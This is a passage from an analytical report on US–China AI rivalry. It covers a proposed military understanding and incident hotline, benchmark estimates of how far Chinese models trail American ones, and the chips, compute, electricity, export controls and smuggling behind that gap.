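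The strictest version would be hard for either country to accept, because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. The weakest would require little change from any army whose generals still order attacks. Under all three, an officer could approve the software's choices without really examining them, spending only six seconds on each target in the last example.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions humans must make. China's army wants AI partly to make decisions faster than its opponents, he said, and human checks take time. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. Without them, it is hard to know where human checks would help most.

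The Shenzhen military understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's report the following week. It covers far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which both governments put the same narrow rule in writing. But it is less well documented, since it is known only from the US treasury secretary, who gave three versions of it.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could use that meeting to put the military understanding in writing, but they will have to divide their attention between AI and trade. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of their trade truce. The Straits Times expects more tension before the truce expires in January, and Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the new chip rules. Tying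 AI more closely to trade would make it easier for a quarrel over chips or rare earths to hold up the incident channel.

### Whether vague agreements are worth having

Critics can object that these agreements constrain no one, because a government can do as it likes and still claim to be keeping them. Vague promises may even do harm, because leaders can point to them when voters or scientists ask for real limits. The military understanding is the most open to this criticism, since its only purpose is to restrict what armies do.

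The objection is less convincing for the incident channel. A hotline is useful if it carries information in time, even if it restricts nobody. The governments that set up the 1963 link did not define an emergency either, and Johnson did not need a definition to know that Soviet officers might misread his aircraft. But those governments did specify exactly what equipment to use and who would receive the messages. American and Chinese officials could leave "incident" loosely defined for now, as long as they name the offices that will answer and make sure the companies report to them.

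Defenders of the September agreements also say that officials can fill in the details later. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report, quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. He sees the working-level talks, military contacts and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable and less dependent on the two leaders' personal diplomacy. The record since 2023 gives their argument only limited support. The Bletchley Declaration did not lead to regular American–Chinese meetings, and the talks lapsed for two years after Geneva. The new dialogue has started better, because the governments set a month for the next exchange. The 1972 naval agreement probably owed much of its success to its annual meetings, where officers who knew the details could complain about particular encounters.

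A hotline between the two governments helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing was angry and may have declined the call to show it. An AI accident could easily happen during a similar dispute. The two governments could reduce the risk of an unanswered call by promising to answer calls about AI incidents even during political disputes, which would put neither at a disadvantage in the AI race.

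## How far apart the best American and Chinese models are

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models anywhere from about two months to a year behind American ones, and sometimes differ for the same model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about two months behind by DeepSeek's own tests and about eight months behind by CAISI's. The estimates therefore give some support both to Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a lot" and to the view that China has almost caught up. They differ mainly because they rely on different tests, some of which are more trustworthy than others.

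### From test scores to months

Testers give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions, and count how many it solves. The percentages are hard to combine, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and older models have often never taken the newer ones. CAISI deals with this by borrowing item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

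$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of completing it. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' successes and failures at once. Statisticians call this the one-parameter version because it describes each task only by its difficulty.

In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted the formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. It then put the models' abilities on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an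 80% chance of success means odds of 4.

V4 Pro scored 800 points, with a margin of error of 28 either way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, with the same margin. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

times the odds. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time. V4 Pro's odds are 4 divided by 14, or about 0.28, which is a 22% chance. If the two margins of error are independent, the true figure probably lies between 18% and 26%.

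How large this gap looks depends on the task:

| Chance that GPT-5.5 solves the task | Chance that V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 5% | 0.4% |

The gap in scores is almost at its widest in the 80% example. Both models nearly always succeed at very easy tasks and nearly always fail at very hard ones, so the same difference in ability could appear as five percentage points or 58, depending on how hard the tester's tasks are.

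CAISI measures the gap in time by finding the earlier American model with the same ability. V4 Pro's nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also drew a trend line through each country's best models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead. If GPT-5 also scores about 800 points, American models gained some 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, a margin of 28 points equals only about half a month. The margin doesn't account for the choice of tests, which matters far more.

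### What the government testers found

CAISI's two broad evaluations of 2026, of V4 Pro in April and of GLM-5.2 after its release in June, used mostly the same tests.

| Test | What it covers | Tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | Yes | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | No | 78% | 44% | 42% |
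| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Yes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Mostly not | 79% | 46% | Not reported |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | Yes | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition maths | Yes | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition maths | Yes | 96% | 96% | 96% |
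| SMT 2025 | School competition maths | Yes | 99% | 96% | 98% |

In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

Much of the apparent fall in the American lead between April and June, from eight months to six, may come from a change in the tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored almost the same on the eight tests that both took. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking puzzles, where CAISI had estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the tasks. The July assessment dropped the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new hacking test, ExploitBench.

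A third evaluation covered only hacking. CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its launch in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and much worse than the leading American models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
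|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated company network, complete runs out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The two institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 only 21% on that test two weeks earlier. Differences of a few points between reports therefore mean little, but a gap of 44 points is meaningful.

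The testers switched off the American models' outer filters for these tests of ability. The scores therefore compare the models' full abilities, and an ordinary customer would get less help from the American ones.

This appears to be the last evaluation of a Chinese model that CAISI published before December. The evidence on newer Chinese models comes from private organizations.

### Measures that show a smaller gap

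Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, and was four months at its shortest.

For 2026, Epoch AI published a slightly different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. This is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese and American models, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The open-weight models were an average of four months behind the closed ones between 1 January and 28 May.

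That is half of CAISI's figure for V4 Pro, but Epoch's method favors open-weight models. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results. It counts the open-weight model as level if that model comes out ahead in as few as 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

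The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter rule. It scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. American models had passed that score by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew daily until a better open-weight model came out. Epoch's average includes that growth, whereas CAISI measures the lag at a model's release, when it is shortest.

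Epoch also found an average gap of eight index points, which it compared to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models that OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's data therefore agree with CAISI's much better than the headline figure of four months suggests.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, publishes another index. The personal web page of yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses an older version of it to find the first closed model that matched each new open-weight one. The results are much kinder to China than CAISI's and are close to what the developers claim for themselves:

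| Source of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding only) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, all domains | About 8 months | About 6 months |

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot compared Kimi K3 with American models on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but beat Anthropic's best model, Claude Fable 5, on only 12.

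Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which is easy to misread. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March, using ratings from Arena's blind votes. Those ratings are on an Elo scale, with the top models near 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would choose the American answer about 56% of the time. The percentage has no meaning, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing anything about the models.

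Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial company's research arm, measures the gap with LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles. In October it put the gap at 3%, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's, which is still a small difference. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

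*Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates that China is 3 to 12 months behind the United States. Almost every other estimate falls within that range.

### Why the measures disagree

Developers can prepare a model for a public test by training it on similar problems, and the test's questions can also end up in its training data. Held-out tests, which the testers keep secret, are harder to prepare for. V4 Pro scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public GPQA-Diamond (90% against 96%) but 34 points below it on the secret PortBench (44% against 78%). Epoch AI also reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than closed models do, plausibly because their developers put more effort into the public ones.

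SWE-Bench Verified is a better comparison for PortBench than GPQA is, because both cover software, while GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions. V4 Pro trails by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. That gap is so much smaller than the one on PortBench that secrecy still seems to have a large effect. But V4 Pro also trails by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public too, so Chinese models are probably weaker at long tasks that an agent must carry out step by step, whether or not the tasks are secret.

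The same weakness appeared in November 2025, when CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (89.3% against 89.8%), but was far behind on Cybench, a hacking test (40% against 73.5%).

Saturated tests hide differences in ability because the best models get nearly everything right. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so the three-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is about one problem. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark suits models of a particular era and that nobody should use one fixed set to judge the gap over time. On an old set, Chinese models will appear to catch up once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly. A new set can also hide a gap if it is so hard that every model fails.

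An index also depends on how its makers weight the tests. A plain average of the nine tests puts V4 Pro 14 points behind GPT-5.5. The gap rises to 20 points if scores are averaged within each domain first, so that the three maths tests together count no more than the abstract puzzles. Leaving out hacking and abstract reasoning cuts it to about 9. None of these choices is wrong, and the most useful average depends on which abilities matter to the reader, such as hacking or helping with physics homework.

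All these measures can also understate the American lead, because they compare public models and American companies don't always release their strongest ones. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. It scored 57% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July tests, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

Counting closed Chinese models could make the estimated American lead smaller. Epoch's open-weight comparison omits them, but adding Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max would have made little difference. It scored 150.2 in April, just below Kimi K2.6. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and if the best of them are ahead of those three companies' models, CAISI overstates the American lead.

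### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of a government that says it is winning the AI race, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to declare American dominance. One of the tests on which Chinese models do worst is PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. Outsiders can't repeat the test, so they have to trust CAISI's results.

CAISI has some good answers. It says it committed to its benchmarks before testing V4 Pro and did not choose them by their results. It ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. For GLM-5.2, it used a maths prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro trailed by 33 points, comes from the independent ARC Prize Foundation.

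The commitment would be more convincing if CAISI published its list before each round of tests, especially since the list changed between April and July. In May the office promised to explain its method more fully, but by November it had stopped publishing its research.

Another objection is that the formula gives each model a single ability, which assumes that a model better than another at hacking is also better at mathematics. Chinese models are nearly level with American ones in mathematics but far behind in hacking, so their rating depends on how many tasks of each type the testers include. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. For GLM-5.2 it also fitted hacking separately, which is the better approach when the domains differ this much. GLM-5.2's lag was two months shorter in hacking than overall, although its hacking scores are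 among its weakest. This can happen where American models are improving quickly, because a large gap in scores then amounts to only a few months.

CAISI's hacking estimate for V4 Pro is also less reliable than it looks. CAISI got the 32% in the table by running a subset of the tasks and using the formula to estimate the rest. CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only hacking test among the nine, so an error there would have affected the overall rating more than an error in any one maths test.

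None of this seems enough to reduce the estimated lag from eight months to two, though six months would be as defensible as eight. V4 Pro would still have clearly trailed GPT-5.5 on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks that DeepSeek left out of its own comparison.

### What the models cost

CAISI gave every model the same limit on how much text it could read and write on each agent task. Chinese models are usually cheaper, so a customer with a fixed budget in dollars can usually buy more attempts from them. Suppose that V4 Pro has a 22% chance of solving a task and that four attempts cost as much as one by GPT-5.5. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The customer also has to recognize the right answer, which is easy for a program that comes with automatic tests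 and hard for legal advice.

How much cheaper the Chinese models are depends on the comparison. The think-tank report on Huxiu found prices up to 17 times lower than those of similar American models on marketplaces such as OpenRouter. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* says that GLM-5.2 can do coding and agent work similar to that of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost, but CAISI's results don't support the claim that the work is similar on harder tasks.

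CAISI's own cost comparison is more careful. CAISI excluded American models that were much weaker than V4 Pro or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. It then added up what each model cost to run on the tasks both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
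|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the system has stored from before | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text but a fifth as much for text the model has already processed. The price of reprocessing matters a great deal for agents because they reread the same files many times. Rereading ten million tokens costs about 15 cents with V4 Pro and 75 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

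DeepSeek has become more competitive on cost. In September 2025 NIST reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less on average. By April 2026 DeepSeek had a modest cost advantage over the closest American model, though far smaller than 17 to 1.

The best Chinese model that CAISI had tested, V4 Pro, was about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper products. In the same comparison, GPT-5.4 mini was rated 749, with a margin of 46, and V4 Pro was rated 800, so the two are statistically indistinguishable.

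### Whether the gap is widening

Most of the series that cover more than one date show the gap holding steady or shrinking until the summer of 2026.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| UK AISI, hacking, open-weight models | 6–10 months (early 2025) | 4–7 months (by July 2026) |
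| Artificial Analysis index, older version | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | 9% (May 2026) | 3% (September 2026) |

Of these measures, only Epoch AI's shows a wider gap, and the change is small. Its average gap rose from seven index points in the earlier period to eight in the later one, with a margin of 7 to 11 on the later figure. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell fastest, from 9% to 3%. It reached 6% in June, after Chinese models took two places in LiveBench's ranking, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). But Bloomberg's measure follows only the best Chinese score on one leaderboard, so a single release can change it a lot.

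Newer evidence mostly shows a larger gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that by late autumn Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. That is a gap of 28%, whereas Bloomberg Intelligence had put it at 3% only weeks earlier. Part of the increase comes from a change in the index, which now includes tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The rest reflects a run of strong American releases.

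Tom's Hardware forecasts that tighter American restrictions could increase the Chinese lag to nine months. The article also treats a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as if it applied to all abilities, but Barry measured only hacking in his Epoch AI report, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. His figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, which might mean that the gap in hacking has stopped closing, although the two groups use different tests.

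The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if progress speeds up. If American models gain 40 Elo points a month, an eight-month lag is a gap of 320 points, which means the American model's odds of succeeding at a given task are about six times the Chinese model's. If they gain 60 a month, the same lag is 480 points, or about 16 times the odds. This may be why some people saw a widening gap in CAISI's results for V4 Pro while others described the lag as steady.

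The best Chinese models have probably stayed about half a year behind the best American ones since early 2025, with swings of two or three months as each side released new models. The American lead has grown again this autumn. It won't be clear whether this is a trend until another round of Chinese models has been tested on the same benchmarks as the last.

### Whether "large" is the right word

Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead counts as "far ahead", and nobody had a clear answer. Calling the gap "large" seems fair for the hardest work that testers can measure, given the fourteenfold difference in odds and the scores of 76% and 32% on ExploitBench. "Large" is the wrong word for science questions and competition maths, because many users would never notice the gap.

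The lead is short when measured in time. Bessent's "substantial lead" reasonably describes a lag of about six months, and David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months is close to CAISI's results. Trump's "by a lot" is defensible if he means ability at difficult tasks, but none of these tests suggests a lead of years.

The lead is even shorter in hacking, where the government most wants to use it. Bessent's shield argument depends on this lead, which is about four months according to both CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and the lower end of UK AISI's range. That would give defenders half the warning that the eight-month figure suggests.

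## What the American lead rests on and whether it will last

American developers lead by about half a year, mainly because they have more computing power. They can buy better chips than Chinese developers can, and many more of them. China generates more electricity and educates more researchers, but neither makes up for its shortage of chips. The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap between the models, so Chinese developers must be using their chips better, learning from American work, or both.

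*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), compares China with the G7 countries and their partners layer by layer. It rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy, and the G7 group as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure. It rates AI models as a draw, a more favorable result for China than CAISI's tests show.

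### Why the best chips are hard to make

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. China has trouble making both.

Factories print transistors onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, and it may not ship them to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has older machines that use light of a longer wavelength, so it prints a single fine layer in several passes, each of which takes time and can introduce errors. In its September report on the Chinese chip designer Huawei, Epoch AI puts SMIC's densest process in mass production at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million in the same area. Epoch expects this two-to-one ratio to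 last until 2030.

Some dies come out faulty. If defects fall at random, the yield (the share of dies that work) is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where $A$ is the area of a die and $D$ the number of defects per unit of area. Take an invented process with 0.3 defects per square centimetre. A standard wafer has room for about 106 dies of 665 square millimetres, and 14% of them work, which makes 14 good dies. The same wafer has room for about 177 dies of 400 square millimetres, and 30% of those work, which makes 53. The smaller dies give more than twice as much usable silicon. Huawei went from dies of the larger size to dies of the smaller size between its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

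High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies wired very densely to the processor. It matters because a chip running a model has to read the model's parameters again for every token it generates. If the model uses 40 billion parameters per token, at one byte each, a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second can read them 100 times a second, while one that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can do so only 40 times, however fast it calculates. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, and China's own memory makers have only begun to produce HBM in quantity.

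### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

The table compares Huawei's strongest chip with two Nvidia chips: the H200, which is the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and the B300, which is from the Blackwell generation. The figures for Huawei's chip come from Epoch, and most of the Nvidia figures come from Nvidia's published specifications. One petaflop is $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| | Ascend 950DT | H200 | B300 |
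|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4-bit arithmetic, petaflops | 2 | Not supported | 13.5 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 144 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4 | 4.8 | 8 |

Huawei's Ascend does half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H200 and has nearly the same memory bandwidth. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing claimed a sixfold advantage for the H200, but that is much closer to its lead over Nvidia's own H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, than to its lead over the Ascend. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are usually said to have an advantage of about seven to one, but that figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly to run finished models. At 8 bits, which DeepSeek has used for training, the B300, a Blackwell chip, is 4.5 times as fast as the Ascend. If the Ascend costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch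 assumes, a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either company, so Huawei's chip may be a better bargain for running models than the sevenfold gap implies.

Production volume is a bigger problem. Epoch converts each company's output into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same theoretical processing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
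| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese HBM | About 1 million | Nearly 100 million |

Huawei therefore makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or 6% at the top of Epoch's range. Its output would barely grow by 2028 because only about 240,000 of this year's 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign HBM that was stockpiled or smuggled. This comparison leaves out other companies in both countries, including Cambricon, which competes with Huawei in China, and Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

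Huawei tries to compensate by joining more chips together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so that each can reach any other at full speed. Huawei already links 384 this way and plans systems of 8,192, but in the larger systems, data travelling between distant chips has to cross shared connections that may be congested. To perform well, such systems need software that keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to using Nvidia's chips.

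Since that failure, Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible.

### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. An Epoch estimate from May 2025 gave China 15% of the world's large clusters, but that dataset covered only a fraction of them. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that such Chinese figures are lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

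A 72% share is about seven times a 10% share, which is less than half the factor of 16 that 80,000 Hours gives. The two estimates probably count different things. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. Epoch's figures imply that the chips China had bought legally or made itself provided roughly 5% or 6%. Without counting smuggled chips, then, the five companies alone had about 13 times as much as China. Including smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9%, with a plausible range of 7% to 13%.

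The largest American data centre is also much bigger than the largest known one in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips. The estimate is based on satellite images of the buildings and cooling towers, company statements and the share of racks reported to be in use, so it could be well off. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. Horinger's capacity in August 2026 matched that of the world's largest site in August 2024, and the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since then. China may have bigger sites that nobody outside the country has measured.

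The American position has one large weakness, its dependence on TSMC. The company makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so a war over Taiwan or a blockade of it would cut off the supply. China would suffer too, and Epoch estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

### Electricity, money and researchers

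China's clearest advantage is electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, most of it solar and wind, while American developers often have to wait for a grid connection. Cheap, plentiful electricity also lets China use less efficient chips. Horinger draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 50% more than a server of real H100s draws per chip. At that rate, ten million H100-equivalents would need 21 gigawatts, which China could supply if it had the chips.

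Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the website *US vs China*, which takes the figures from Stanford's AI Index. The ratio of 23 to one overstates the American advantage in funding, because the figures leave out Chinese state funds and what companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits.

Whether China or the United States has more top AI researchers depends on whether they are counted by where they studied or where they work. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American laboratories thus depend heavily on people educated in China. If more of these researchers stayed in China or returned, each one China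 gained would be one the United States lost, which is true of no other input here. Patents are a poor guide. China and the United States dominate applications for generative AI patents, but Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of theirs abroad, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), so examiners in other countries never review most of them.

### Export controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the controls. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes how they began on 7 October 2022 and tightens them.

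| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Requires licences for advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| October 2023 | Extends the limits to more chips |
| December 2024 | Adds HBM and more chip-making equipment |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 as well; Washington relents in July |
| January 2026 | Opens the way to licences for chips such as the H200 |
| November 2026 | Covers five other countries and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad |

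Under the January change, Washington reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers buy, and the buyer must screen its own users.

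Few H200s then reached China. In the spring, customs disputes and Washington's demands to monitor how buyers used the chips held up deliveries, while Chinese authorities told companies to choose domestic chips, according to Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году*. Beijing had also restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, after Washington allowed its export again. China's present chip shortage is therefore at least partly a result of its own policy.

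The rule of 16 November 2026 targets chips that China obtains through other countries. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, so an American cloud company can keep building in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for permission. The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports that Singapore is looking for a way to keep "trusted access" for its firms.

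The rule also covers renting chips. A data centre anywhere needs a licence to give companies based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. The unit multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The invented model from the start of this report, which needs 950 chip-years of arithmetic, would take 15 months on that many chips. Below the threshold, a Chinese company can still run models or do small experiments, but it cannot train a competitive model. Existing suppliers have until mid-February to obtain licences, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*.

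China can retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials whose supply it dominates. It suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to NDTV.

### How many chips arrive regardless

Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Researchers start from court cases and press reports and then estimate how much nobody noticed.

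| Source | Period | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares the three, reaches its figure in two ways. One method adds up the alleged diversions, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounts those that may be false, and scales up for undetected ones. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each sells. The medians are 530,000 and 700,000, respectively. They are closer than their ranges would suggest, but the two methods share some evidence and both rely on guesses. For example, Epoch puts the share of smuggling that is detected anywhere from 10% to 80%.

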